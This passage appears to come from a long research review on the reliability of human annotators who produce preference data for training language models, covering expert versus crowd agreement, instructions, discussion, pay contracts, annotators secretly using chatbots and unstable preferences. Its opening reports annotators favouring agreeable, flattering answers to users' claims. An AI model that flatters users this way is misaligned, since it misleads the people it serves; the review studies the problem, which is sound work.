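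The Community Alignment annotators weren't necessarily better at resisting flattery, because the datasets also had different prompts and answers, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that people were asked for different things. A visitor to Chatbot Arena may vote for whatever pleases them, while a Community Alignment annotator may think more explicitly about values. As the consequences of the user's claim grew, the preference for agreeable answers rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in Anthropic's data. These results are evidence about groups of annotators and their tasks, so they only suggest what might distinguish one annotator from another.

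### Interpreting before comparing

OpenAI's summarization annotators wrote "naive interpretations" of the summaries before reading the post. Stiennon and colleagues don't report comparing results with and without this step, so the claim that it helps rests on the judgment of people who had seen the annotators' notes.

The misplaced answers in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues are indirect evidence that it may help to record what an answer claims before deciding how good it is, since a general impression may colour narrower judgements. A note such as "set the oven to 200 °C" gives the annotator a claim to check, unlike "friendly and thorough".

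The step may be less useful for comparing answers than for comparing summaries. Someone who reads a summary may never see the post, so the summary has to make sense alone, but the person who asked about the oven already knows the question. To test the step on answers, a developer could randomly assign annotators to write interpretations or skip them, then compare both groups' choices with judgements researchers reached after discussion. The developer would also have to check whether any improvement was worth the extra time.

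### Does a good annotator stay good on another task?

None of these studies settles whether being a strong annotator is a stable trait. OpenAI kept its good annotators for the whole summarization project, which suggests the researchers expected them to remain good at that work, but it doesn't show that they would have been good at judging poems or medical advice.

Small changes to a task can also change what counts as doing it well. When Stiennon and colleagues moved from Reddit posts to news articles, they told annotators to put less weight on smooth sentences and on matching the purpose of the original. An annotator who had mastered the Reddit rules and kept applying them would have done worse on the news articles. Adaptability may therefore matter as much as skill at the first task, though the researchers didn't measure adaptability separately.

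A proper study of whether skill carries over between tasks would give the same people several tasks, with enough questions in each to measure everyone accurately. Suppose annotators agree with a reference 73% of the time on average, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 4 points. On a test of 100 questions, luck adds a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Even if skill carried over perfectly, scores on two such tests would correlate at only about 0.45. With 1,000 questions per task, the correlation would be about 0.89. Researchers who used too few questions could easily find a weak correlation and wrongly conclude that skill doesn't carry over.

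Until someone runs a large enough study, a developer has reason to retest its annotators whenever the task changes, as DeepMind did with its "super raters".

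## Are subject experts better annotators than crowd workers?

Developers can check annotators' degrees and work history before they judge any comparisons, which makes subject knowledge an attractive hiring criterion. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still recruiting human specialists even though they had the strongest language models. The companies evidently thought specialists were worth paying for, but that doesn't show how well specialists judge. To measure that, researchers would need experts and non-experts to judge the same comparisons, and an independent check on who was right. MultiPref, the dataset behind the estimates of length bias, has both groups' judgments of the same comparisons but no independent check.

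### Two experts and two crowd workers

In MultiPref, a preference dataset Miranda and colleagues released in 2024, two crowd workers and two experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. The comparisons cover 5,323 prompts, with answers from six language models. Experts needed a graduate degree in the relevant field, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on reward models that uses the dataset. Annotators marked their preference on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and separately judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

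Miranda and colleagues assumed that annotators within each group did not differ from one another and left testing this to others. Jha (2026) tested it in *Whose Gold?* and found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of comparisons.

The experts agreed more often than chance would predict, though not by much. Jha's method treats a tie as a third label, so an expert who marked a tie disagrees with one who picked a winner. About 26% of the judgements in MultiPref are ties. Two people who chose at random, with ties that common, would disagree about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. On these figures, the experts' kappa would be a little over 0.2.

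Jha doesn't give the same figure for crowd workers, but his other numbers allow a rough estimate. Both groups were unanimous on 27.6% of comparisons, and the experts were unanimous on 49.9%, so the crowd workers were unanimous on about 55% of the comparisons where the experts were. They probably did no better on the comparisons that divided the experts, which would put their overall rate at 55% or lower. A graduate degree doesn't seem to have made annotators much more or less consistent.

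Jha then looked at the 2,885 comparisons on which each group was unanimous. The experts' label differed from the crowd workers' on 23.6% of them. In most of these cases one group had marked a tie, but on 9.2% of the comparisons the groups chose opposite winners.

Some of these reversals would have happened without any difference in expertise. Suppose that on every comparison 82% of annotators, expert or not, favour the same answer, and nobody marks ties. If two randomly chosen pairs of annotators are each unanimous, they will name opposite winners about 9% of the time. Jha's second dataset, MT-Bench, has two knowledgeable groups of annotators, the benchmark's own authors and experts they had recruited. The two groups named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparisons, about as often as experts and crowd workers did.

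A researcher could check whether expertise explains the 9.2% by regrouping the MultiPref annotators into pairs of one expert and one crowd worker. If these mixed pairs reversed each other just as often, expertise would explain little of it. Even a clear difference between experts and crowd workers would not show which group was more accurate, because MultiPref has no answer key.

### Why the ranking of models stayed the same

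Jha also ranked the six language models by how often their answers won, and the ranking was the same with the experts' labels as with the crowd workers'.

Crowd workers can disagree with experts on many individual labels and still produce the same ranking if the disagreements cancel out. Suppose experts prefer model X to model Y in 520 of 1,000 comparisons, and crowd workers pick the opposite winner in 92 of the 1,000. If 50 of X's wins go to Y and 42 of Y's wins go to X, X still wins 512 comparisons and stays ahead. If 70 go to Y and 22 go to X, the disagreement rate is the same, but X wins only 472 and falls behind Y.

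Whether crowd workers rank models in the same order as experts also depends on how close the models' win rates are. Switching from experts to crowd workers typically moved a model's win rate by about 2 percentage points, while the gaps between neighbours in the ranking ranged from 0.8 to 11 points. The closest two models had a 38% chance of swapping places. When Jha repeatedly resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed position 28% of the time.

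Adding more models within the same range would narrow the gaps between them. Jha estimates an 86% chance that changing the annotators would reorder a ranking of ten models, and says it would almost certainly reorder a ranking of twenty. These estimates assume that shifts in different models' win rates are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, which is hard to verify with six models. The rule for settling split votes also matters. Four of the five rules Jha tried left the ranking unchanged, but the fifth moved four of the six models.

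### Which uses suffer

Cancellation doesn't help a developer who uses labels one at a time. Jha names three such uses: training reward models, assigning comparisons to annotators, and validating a language model that judges answers in place of people. He tested only the third and calls the other two conjecture.

Random disagreement between experts and crowd workers would mostly add noise to a reward model's scores, but if crowd workers consistently preferred simpler explanations, for example, the model would learn that preference too.

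To test automated judges, Jha had three openly available language models compare pairs of answers from MultiPref, showing each pair in both orders. The table includes only comparisons where a model gave the same verdict in both orders.

| Judge | Agreement with expert majority | Agreement with crowd majority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points |
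| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points |

A company could report 54% agreement with people for the first model if it tested the model against crowd workers, but 47% if it used experts.

All three gaps are statistically significant, but the evidence for them is weaker than the table suggests. The models reversed their verdict on 24% to 45% of comparisons when the answers swapped places. When Jha included all the comparisons, the gaps shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and two of the three were no longer significant. An earlier run of Qwen3.6-27B on half as many comparisons was also inconclusive.

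Nobody knows why the models lean towards the crowd workers. Jha now suspects that developers trained the models on crowd workers' preferences, but he couldn't check this. He first attributed the lean to random noise in the models' verdicts, but noise would make the gap largest for the most consistent model, which in fact had the smallest gap. Neither explanation would mean that the crowd workers were right.

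### What annotators disagreed about

Subject knowledge can settle a disagreement between annotators only if the disagreement is about the subject. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the 39% of MultiPref comparisons on which annotators favoured different answers and at least one had a strong preference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues read a small sample of these and recorded the likely causes of disagreement, sometimes several for one comparison.

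Length was the most common cause of disagreement, at 38%. One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the annotators had to choose between a 356-word list of considerations and a 53-word reply that it depends on the person. A jeweller has no special authority on which reply is better. Unclear prompts and formatting each contributed to 20% of the disagreements, while factual mistakes and other errors contributed to 14%.

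Expertise might matter more often than that, because the researchers could only record errors they noticed. If an answer about drug interactions contained a mistake that only a pharmacist would spot, they could easily have attributed the disagreement to length. If all four annotators missed the same error and agreed, the comparison would never have entered the sample.

Expertise could even make an annotator's judgment worse in some disagreements. One category of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues identify is complexity, where annotators differ over how much the answer should assume the user knows. In their example, a user has overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and wants an explanation. A physicist might prefer the more technical answer because it is more precise, and forget that the user is a beginner. The researchers didn't test whether experts do this.

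### Knowledge that annotators can look up

An annotator doesn't need to know a fact if she can check it. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a team of fewer than 20 trained annotators could use search engines and language models but had to make the final decision themselves. They had to search the web for fact-checking tasks and have a language model run the code for coding tasks.

The researchers later had some of the comparisons relabelled in different ways and measured agreement with the original human labels. They separated objective comparisons, which had uncontroversial labels, from subjective ones, on which people might reasonably disagree.

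| Who made the new labels | Objective comparisons | Subjective comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| People with language models | 87% | 77% |
| People with language models, plus similar examples that people had already labelled | 93% | 84% |

Access to language models was associated with a 6-point gain on objective comparisons and a 1-point gain on subjective ones, as one would expect if the models mainly supply facts and check calculations.

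However, the original annotators had used the same kinds of tools. If a language model gave the same wrong answer both times and the annotators believed it, their shared mistake would count as agreement. The 6 points therefore measure how much closer people with tools came to the original labels, some of which may be wrong.

A separate experiment avoids this problem by testing reward models trained on the labels. The same annotators curated three similar sets of comparisons. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, the reward model's average score on standard tests rose by 0.4 points from 71.0. It rose by 1.1 points when they also had notes on the type of task and the qualities a good answer needed, and by 3.2 points when they followed the full procedure with search and language models. The 0.4-point gain is too small to mean much, since models trained on the three sets before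 curation differed by up to 0.6 points. The 3.2-point gain is much larger, but it reflects the combined effect of the tools and the stricter procedure.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* also reports that people without subject knowledge found some comparisons hard to judge. The researchers considered language models with tools the only practical solution in such cases, short of paying for experts. Neither experiment included a group of experts, so the results don't show whether a mathematician would do better than a layperson with a good tool, though the mathematician might at least notice the tool's mistakes sooner.

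### Specialists in science, code and languages

NVIDIA hired specialists to annotate HelpSteer3-Preference, which contains 40,476 comparisons. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge questions on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), work experience in software engineering to judge code, and fluency to judge other languages. The requirements were lower for general questions. Three to five people judged each comparison and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web but not use language models.

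In Wang and colleagues' data, the specialists agreed with one another about as well as the general annotators did. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was 0.896 for general questions, 0.894 for STEM, 0.897 for code and 0.857 for other languages.

These figures are much higher than the 0.268 that Zhang and colleagues calculated for MultiPref, but Wang and colleagues removed much of the disagreement first. For each comparison, they kept the three judgements that were closest together and dropped the comparison if even those were far apart. Suppose five annotators rate a pair on NVIDIA's scale, where −3 means answer 1 is much better and 3 means answer 2 is much better. If their ratings are −3, −2, −2, 1 and 2, the procedure keeps the first three, and the finished dataset doesn't show that two of the five preferred answer 2. The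 published kappas therefore might not show whether specialists disagreed more or less than general annotators before this step.

Surprisingly, a reward model trained only on the code specialists' choices did worse on coding tests than one trained only on the STEM specialists' choices. On the coding section of JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can pick the correct answer, it scored 54.8% against 66.7%. Those scores are consistent with a section of just 42 questions, so the gap may amount to five questions. On RM-Bench, another test of code, the gap was smaller, at 65.5% against 68.5%.

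Wang and colleagues suspect that the instructions explain this result. NVIDIA told the code annotators to consider whether the code worked, had enough comments and followed an accepted style, but both tests score only correctness. An experienced programmer following those instructions could reasonably prefer readable code with a small bug to correct code that nobody else could maintain, and a reward model trained on such choices would score lower on the tests. If this explanation is right, the specialists followed their instructions, but the tests measured only part of what they were asked to judge.

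### Knowing the subject and judging the answer

Even experts with the same training and the same instructions can judge very differently. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 language model responses to invented mental health messages. The psychiatrists rated eight qualities, using a shared scoring guide that the researchers had calibrated.

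The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if raters give identical scores and close to 0 if their scores have almost no consistent relation to the answers. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the qualities, below a common minimum of 0.40. Agreement was lowest on suicide and self-harm, where mistakes could do the most damage. In interviews, one psychiatrist prioritized safety, another prioritized keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture.

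The psychiatrists might have agreed more if they had compared answers instead of rating them. Their average scores differed by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale, but someone who scores every answer lower by the same amount will still choose the same one as best. Differences in strictness don't explain the disagreements in the interviews, though. Two psychiatrists who know the field equally well could choose opposite answers if one wants the model to direct a suicidal user to emergency help at once and the other wants it to keep the user talking.

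Medicine also has many questions that training should help answer, such as whether a dose is safe. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) argues that ordinary users may overlook inaccuracies or fail to see why a dietary restriction matters. In the study, ten dietitians agreed with a language model's choices between answers 68% of the time, and ten clinical psychologists agreed 64% of the time. The model was therefore a poor stand-in for the experts, but these rates don't measure how often the experts were right.

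The case for experts is therefore strongest when one answer contains a mistake that a non-expert would miss and couldn't easily look up, as can happen in medicine, advanced mathematics or code, though the evidence for this is mostly indirect. None of these studies shows that experts are clearly better at judging tone, length or general helpfulness.

Subject knowledge also doesn't help an annotator who doesn't use it. Even if Ben were a pastry chef and knew that 200 °C is too hot for the cake, he would still choose the longer answer without reading it. Chloe, who read both answers and misremembered the formula, could have got the comparison right with a calculator. A developer who hires specialists still has to test them on comparisons like the ones they will judge, under the same instructions.

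## Can training, feedback and pay make annotators more reliable?

An annotator's test score depends on her working conditions as well as her ability. She may judge better with clearer instructions, more time or a stronger reason to concentrate, all of which a developer can change. Clearer instructions and discussion seem to make annotators agree more often, but there is much less evidence that these measures, or better pay, make them more accurate.

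### Clearer instructions

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) describes a set of comparisons for testing models that judge answers about images. For general questions, three annotators marked whether each of two answers was correct, then which was better or whether they were about equal. In pilot rounds, some annotators objected to details that were unclear from the image, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil.

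The researchers rewrote the instructions to focus on major errors and omissions. An annotator should ignore the puddle but penalize "this is a photo of a person" when it is meant to be a detailed description, because it leaves out nearly everything.

All three annotators gave the same verdict on correctness 61% of the time before the changes and 75% afterwards. Since the verdict was yes or no, this means any two of them agreed about 74% of the time before and 83% afterwards. The share of comparisons with no disagreement over which answer was better rose from 63% to 75%.

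Yasunaga and colleagues refined the instructions over several pilots but don't report a randomised comparison of the old and new versions, so practice or easier examples could explain some of the gain.

The new instructions also narrowed the question. Suppose one annotator notices a small mistake that the other two miss. Under the old instructions, she might mark the answer as incorrect while they mark it as correct. Under the new ones, she also marks it as correct because the mistake is minor, so all three agree even though nobody has become better at spotting mistakes. This gives a cleaner measurement to a developer that cares only about major errors, but it discards some information that would help a developer train its model to avoid small ones.

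### Talking it over

Discussion had a larger effect in OpenAI's summarization project. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another on about 65–80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. They may have corrected each other's mistakes, or one person may only have given way.

Suppose two researchers are each right 84% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 73% of comparisons, and discussion then settles the other 27%, leaving them in complete agreement. Their joint answers will be right 97% of the time if the person with the right answer always wins, but still only 84% of the time if the more stubborn person always wins, whether right or wrong.

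A developer could test whether the more stubborn annotator or the one who is right prevails by having separate pairs discuss the same comparisons. If the more stubborn annotator always prevails, two pairs' joint answers will match 73% of the time, as often as two individuals' answers do. If the annotator who is right always prevails, they will match 95% of the time. Real discussions probably fall in between. Annotators can easily settle whether a summary misstates the post by looking at the post, but they have no such check on whether accuracy matters more than coverage.

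Discussing every comparison would also be too expensive for a large dataset. Discussion is mainly useful in training, where annotators discuss a few comparisons and then apply what they learned when working alone. The 95% figure doesn't measure how well they do so, because it covers only comparisons that the researchers had discussed.

### Training to a common standard

Personnel psychologists developed frame-of-reference training for managers who rate their employees. The trainer explains which qualities to rate and what good, average and poor performance looks like for each. Trainees then rate some examples, and the trainer tells them how experts rated the same examples and why.

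OpenAI trained its summarization annotators in a similar way. Some annotators also scored summaries on a seven-point scale, and their instructions described what deserved a 1, a 4 or a 7 for each quality. For example, a summary that contained anything not in the original post could score at most 5 for accuracy. The instructions included several summaries that the researchers had scored, with explanations.

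This kind of training should help when the developer has a standard that annotators don't yet know. It could teach them that a dangerous oven temperature outweighs a friendly tone. It wouldn't help Chloe remember the conversion formula. In the original oven question, where both answers are correct, it would only teach annotators which one the trainer prefers.

Results from personnel psychology may also overstate how much training helps annotators who compare answers. Training managers is partly a way to get strict and lenient ones to use the rating scale in the same way, and strictness matters much less when people only choose between answers.

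It is hard to tell from a finished project how much training improved its annotators. Suppose five candidates agree with the researchers 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80% of the time, an average of 70%. If the developer trains all five and keeps the best three, the average will be 75% even if the training taught them nothing. OpenAI both trained its annotators and removed the weakest, so their final agreement rate reflects selection as well as learning. Its researchers also worked more closely with annotators than in the project's less successful predecessor, but they changed how they collected comparisons too, gathering them in large batches between rounds of training the model. To isolate the effect of training annotators, a developer would have to randomly choose which candidates to train and then test all of them, including those it would normally dismiss.

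### Watching for drift

Annotators can also drift from a standard after learning it. OpenAI's check for drift found little change in the group as a whole, but it couldn't track individuals. Annotators also discussed difficult comparisons among themselves in the shared chat room, where a misleading rule of thumb can spread as easily as a good one.

Drift in one annotator is hard to detect. Suppose an annotator's agreement with the researchers falls from 75% to 70%. The researchers would have to check about 640 of her comparisons from before the fall and 640 from after it for the difference to be twice its standard error. For most annotators, the researchers will notice only large changes.

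### Paying for care

A developer could also pay annotators to be careful, but being careful takes effort that the developer can't see. Economists call this problem moral hazard. *How Humans Help LLMs* analyses it with a principal-agent model, in which a company (the principal) announces how it will pay, and an annotator (the agent) then chooses the commitment level η that suits her best.

The following example, with invented figures, shows how such a contract works. Ana makes 1,000 comparisons a week, and the company shows her another 200 that she has judged before. She repeats 90% of her earlier choices if she is always careful and 50% if she always guesses, so if she is careful on a share η of the comparisons, she repeats 50% + 40% × η on average. Care is tiring, and she would want $200 × η² a week to make up for it, which is $50 for being careful on half of the comparisons and $200 for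 being careful on all of them.

Suppose the company pays $9.50 for each percentage point by which her repeat rate exceeds 50%. This brings her 40 × $9.50 × η, or $380 × η, on average. After subtracting the cost of her effort, she is left with

$380 × η − $200 × η²

which is $176 at η = 0.8, $180.50 at η = 0.95 and $180 at η = 1. Her best choice is to be careful on 95% of comparisons. The pay is linear, since every extra point earns the same amount.

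The company could instead pay a fixed bonus if she repeats at least 168 of the 200 choices. With a bonus of $260, she again does best by being careful on about 95% of comparisons. With the base pay in the table, she earns about the same on average under both contracts.

| | Linear pay | Bonus for passing a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay per week | $500 | $610 |
| Extra pay | $9.50 per point above 50% | $260 for at least 168 repeats |
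| Average total at η = 0.95 | About $860 | About $860 |
| Standard deviation from luck | About $22 | About $49 |

Under the threshold contract, Ana loses the whole bonus about one week in 27 even though she has worked as carefully as usual. Most people dislike this risk, so the company has to offer higher average pay to make up for it. The extra pay needed grows roughly with the square of the standard deviation of her pay, so it is about five times as large under the threshold contract.

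### Why a threshold does worse

Checking more comparisons reduces the role of luck under both contracts, but more slowly under the threshold. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares each contract with an ideal in which the company can see η directly. If the company checks n comparisons, its shortfall from that ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n with linear pay and to 1/√(n log n) with a threshold. Going from 200 checks to 800 would cut the shortfall by 75% with linear pay, but only by about 55% with a threshold. The paper also proves that no contract can improve on the 1/n rate.

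This is because annotators adjust their care to the pass mark. If Ana is far above it, being a little less careful hardly affects her chance of the bonus, so she takes less care. As Liu and colleagues explain, when the company checks more comparisons and measures her care more precisely, she can safely move closer to the pass mark. She therefore always runs some risk of failing through bad luck. Under linear pay, each extra careful comparison is worth as much as the last, so she has no pass mark to aim just above.

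A threshold would do much better if annotators could choose only among a few fixed levels of care. If Ana had to be careful on either 80% or 95% of comparisons, a pass mark between the two would soon distinguish one level from the other, and the shortfall would shrink exponentially as checks increased. *How Humans Help LLMs* calls this unrealistic because people can vary their care by small amounts. The advantage of linear pay also depends on annotators disliking risk, since someone who cared only about average earnings wouldn't mind swings in pay.

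These results come from mathematics and simulations. None of the studies paid people under the two contracts and compared their work. The Prolific experiment by Liu and colleagues offered every participant a bonus, so it couldn't show whether the bonus made them more careful.

The simulations were also optimistic about how consistent careful people are. Most of them used δ = 0.02, which means that a careful annotator repeats 99% of her choices. *How Humans Help LLMs* measures how much one repeated comparison reveals about η by its Fisher information:

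information = c² / (1 − c²η²)

where c is 1 − δ. In the small retest after three days, a generous reading gave a δ of about 0.46. At η = 0.95, a company would then need about 18 times as many repeats for linear pay to come equally close to the ideal.

Paying for consistency would also reward the wrong people. Ben, who repeats every choice without reading anything, would earn $975 a week, more than Ana, and other annotators could learn to copy him. Well-chosen gold questions could remove his advantage, but annotators have more reason to look for weaknesses in any measurement when more of their pay depends on it.

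### Working conditions

Pay can't make annotators careful if their working conditions don't allow it. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the trade union Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15. More than half of the respondents given an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the work accurately. Among all respondents, 87% said they were regularly assigned tasks for which they had not been adequately trained. The report also lists unclear evaluation metrics as one of the ways workers lack control over their jobs.

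This is testimony from workers, published by organisations that campaign for them. The survey also covers many other kinds of data work, such as rating search results, and it didn't test whether people with more time or training made better choices. But a time limit could plausibly make a careful annotator careless. At 250 words a minute, the average comparison in the mouse-tracking study of reading habits takes about 85 seconds to read once. If the limit were 60 seconds, even Ana would have to skip part of it. A developer that saw only her score might replace her with another annotator who would also have to skip part of it.

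Workers in the survey reported a median wage of $15 an hour. About two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Yasunaga and colleagues offered their experts $250 an hour, but for different work, so the gap doesn't show how much paying more improves reliability.

### When annotators use AI

An annotator who is short of time or interest can ask a chatbot to judge instead. Cox (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media, in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, that multiple OpenAI contractors had been fired for doing this. According to IBTimes Australia's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, 404 Media saw internal documents and spoke to three contractors, one of whom said colleagues used AI "all the time".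 Some projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, but the accounts don't establish what share of them use AI.

Two of the three had worked for Mercor, a company that supplies contractors for this work. Mercor said that its contracts forbid the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

Reviewers of contractors' work have to catch AI use without detection software, which their guidelines call unreliable. They look for repetitive phrasing, heavy use of em dashes and unusually fast work, and judge the overall pattern. Most of these clues are in written text. If an annotator asks a chatbot which answer is better and clicks on its choice, the only clues a developer has might be her speed and the wording of any explanation she had to write.

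The guidelines also bar reviewers from saying why they suspect someone, since that would help people avoid detection. This is reasonable for catching violations but conflicts with training, because a wrongly suspected contractor can't find out what to change.

Some annotators submit unreliable ratings without using a chatbot. Another contractor, who had worked for several companies, told 404 Media that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one, and doubted that it made much difference. Clear gold questions should catch someone who does this all the time.

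AI use is harder to catch because it can make annotators look more reliable. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how a language model's suggestions affect annotators. They hired 410 people to label the themes in quotations from community conversations, mostly about health and vaccination during the pandemic. Some worked alone, while others saw suggested labels, which in most groups came from GPT-4. Five people labelled each quotation.

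| New York conversations | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per quotation | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people also chose | 8% | 28–38% |

People who saw suggestions were more confident in their answers but no faster, though they may have spent some of that time answering a question about how useful the suggestions were. They failed checks of basic understanding about as often as people who worked alone, so those checks would not have revealed the model's influence.

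The suggestions also changed the overall findings. In one group, the number of quotations labelled as about "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19. When the researchers graded GPT-4 against the assisted labels, its average score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect, although its own labels hadn't changed.

Labelling themes is a different task from comparing answers, and participants were shown the suggestions instead of seeking them out. Schroeder and colleagues also could not independently check whether the assisted labels were better. But a similar effect on comparisons would undermine several checks that developers rely on. Two annotators who secretly follow the same chatbot will agree with each other more often than careful colleagues do. A method that infers accuracy from agreement could then give them the most weight, and their greater confidence would seem to justify that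 weight.

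## When is disagreement an error, and when a difference in values?

Careful annotators can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they want different things from an answer. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks which concepts to include in a video game about overthrowing the US government. One answer refuses, and the other takes up the idea enthusiastically. Suppose four annotators choose the refusal and a fifth, Ines, chooses the helpful answer. Whether she has made a mistake depends on what the developer wanted from her.

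### Three roles for an annotator

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles annotators can have. Annotators who act as an extension of the developer make the choices the developer would make if it had time. Those who provide evidence tell the developer something it doesn't know, either a fact or what a community thinks. Those with authority have a say in how the model behaves because they represent the public, whether or not they know more than the developer.

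| Role of annotators | Is Ines wrong? | What happens to her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the developer | Only if the developer would have refused | The developer can overrule it, and can drop her if she differs too often |
| Evidence about a fact, such as whether the answer would help a real plot | Only if the facts are against her | Her knowledge of the subject determines its weight |
| Evidence about a community's views | No, if she gives her own view honestly | The developer records a split of 4 to 1 |
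| Authority | No, though she may lose the vote | It counts equally under a fair voting rule |

Answer keys and agreement rates are therefore reasonable tests only for some annotator roles. Coyne argues that neither makes sense when annotators represent a community's views or have authority of their own, because nobody should expect a varied public to agree.

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. He classifies Anthropic's early project as evidence because it let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. His example of authority is jury learning, a 2022 method that predicts each annotator's judgement and lets its user decide whose judgements count, and in what proportion.

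Problems arise when a developer mixes the roles. If it wants to know a community's standards, removing annotators who disagree with its staff defeats the purpose. An instruction to choose the "helpful, truthful, and harmless" answer also leaves unclear whose idea of harm annotators should apply. Coyne suggests this may partly explain low agreement rates, but doesn't test this explanation.

He recommends giving annotators different roles for different questions. The developer can decide the model's tone, people with relevant knowledge can check a medication dose, and a representative group can decide whether the model should take a stance on a disputed election. This would be hard to apply to most existing data, which records a single overall choice and so doesn't show whether Ines chose the helpful answer for its politics or its friendly tone.

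### Is there always a preference to measure?

Each of these roles assumes that the annotator has a view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often have none. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study in which people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related.

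Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar cases in PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated language models' answers, many of them on controversial subjects (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). They found 44 cases in which one person had given the same model's identical answer to the same prompt two scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They sorted these cases into four types.

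| Type | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no real view | A standard greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot, from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact: the person misread or misunderstood the task | An answer that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
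| Genuine but unsettled preference | An answer agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

The researchers propose that developers tell these types apart by showing an item again later, rewording it, changing the order of the answers, or comparing an annotator's judgements on related items. They associate instability over time with non-attitudes and sensitivity to wording with constructed preferences. None of these four checks would catch an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean comforting when the developer meant informative.

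The counts in the table are weak evidence that preferences are often absent. The researchers classified each case partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about that kind of content. They decided that nobody could have one about greetings, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases of generic small talk were classified as non-attitudes. They also drew their cases from inconsistent ratings, so the table doesn't show how common non-attitudes are overall.

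Their broader estimate is that ratings conflicted in 136 of 683 similar pairs. But in 70 of the 136, the two answers weren't identical, so the person may simply have liked one better.

Even identical answers may have been shown beside different alternatives. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *PRISM-X* that PRISM participants rated up to four answers side by side at the start of a conversation and two at each later turn, using a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" that hid the numbers. A plain greeting might score 100 beside a broken reply and 50 beside a warmer greeting. A participant whose scores change this way could still prefer the same greeting every time she compared the same two, and a reward model trained on comparisons learns only from which answer she prefers.

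### The test on harmful prompts

The second test used *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined seven pairs of similar prompts and considered the prompts in three pairs equivalent. For those pairs, a person's two ratings still differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different words.

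In the other four pairs, the researchers expected one prompt to seem more harmful. In 7.9% of cases, people contradicted them by more than 15 points. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse, and some of those choices are debatable. In one pair, both prompts asked which household objects people use to injure themselves, and one added that the user wanted to avoid the risks. The researcher expected people to find that version less harmful, but someone who suspected a pretext could reasonably disagree.

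The paper's most prominent result is that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points. The effects appear smaller in its detailed results. The researchers split annotators at the median level of inconsistency and simulated panels of five. Panels from the more consistent half reached a different verdict from panels drawn from all annotators on 17 of 150 prompts (11%), and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11 (7%). These add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine two separate comparisons.

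The 13 points are the difference between the two halves' average ratings. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

"Inconsistent" also has an unusual meaning in this result. The researchers compared how much a person's ratings varied within a topic with how much they varied across random sets of prompts, and nobody rated the same prompt twice. An annotator who gave every privacy prompt 80 and every finance prompt 20 would look perfectly consistent, while one who judged more carefully and distinguished mild privacy requests from serious ones would look less consistent. Li and colleagues had deliberately chosen prompts that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, so there were real differences to notice.

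### No preference, or a hard question?

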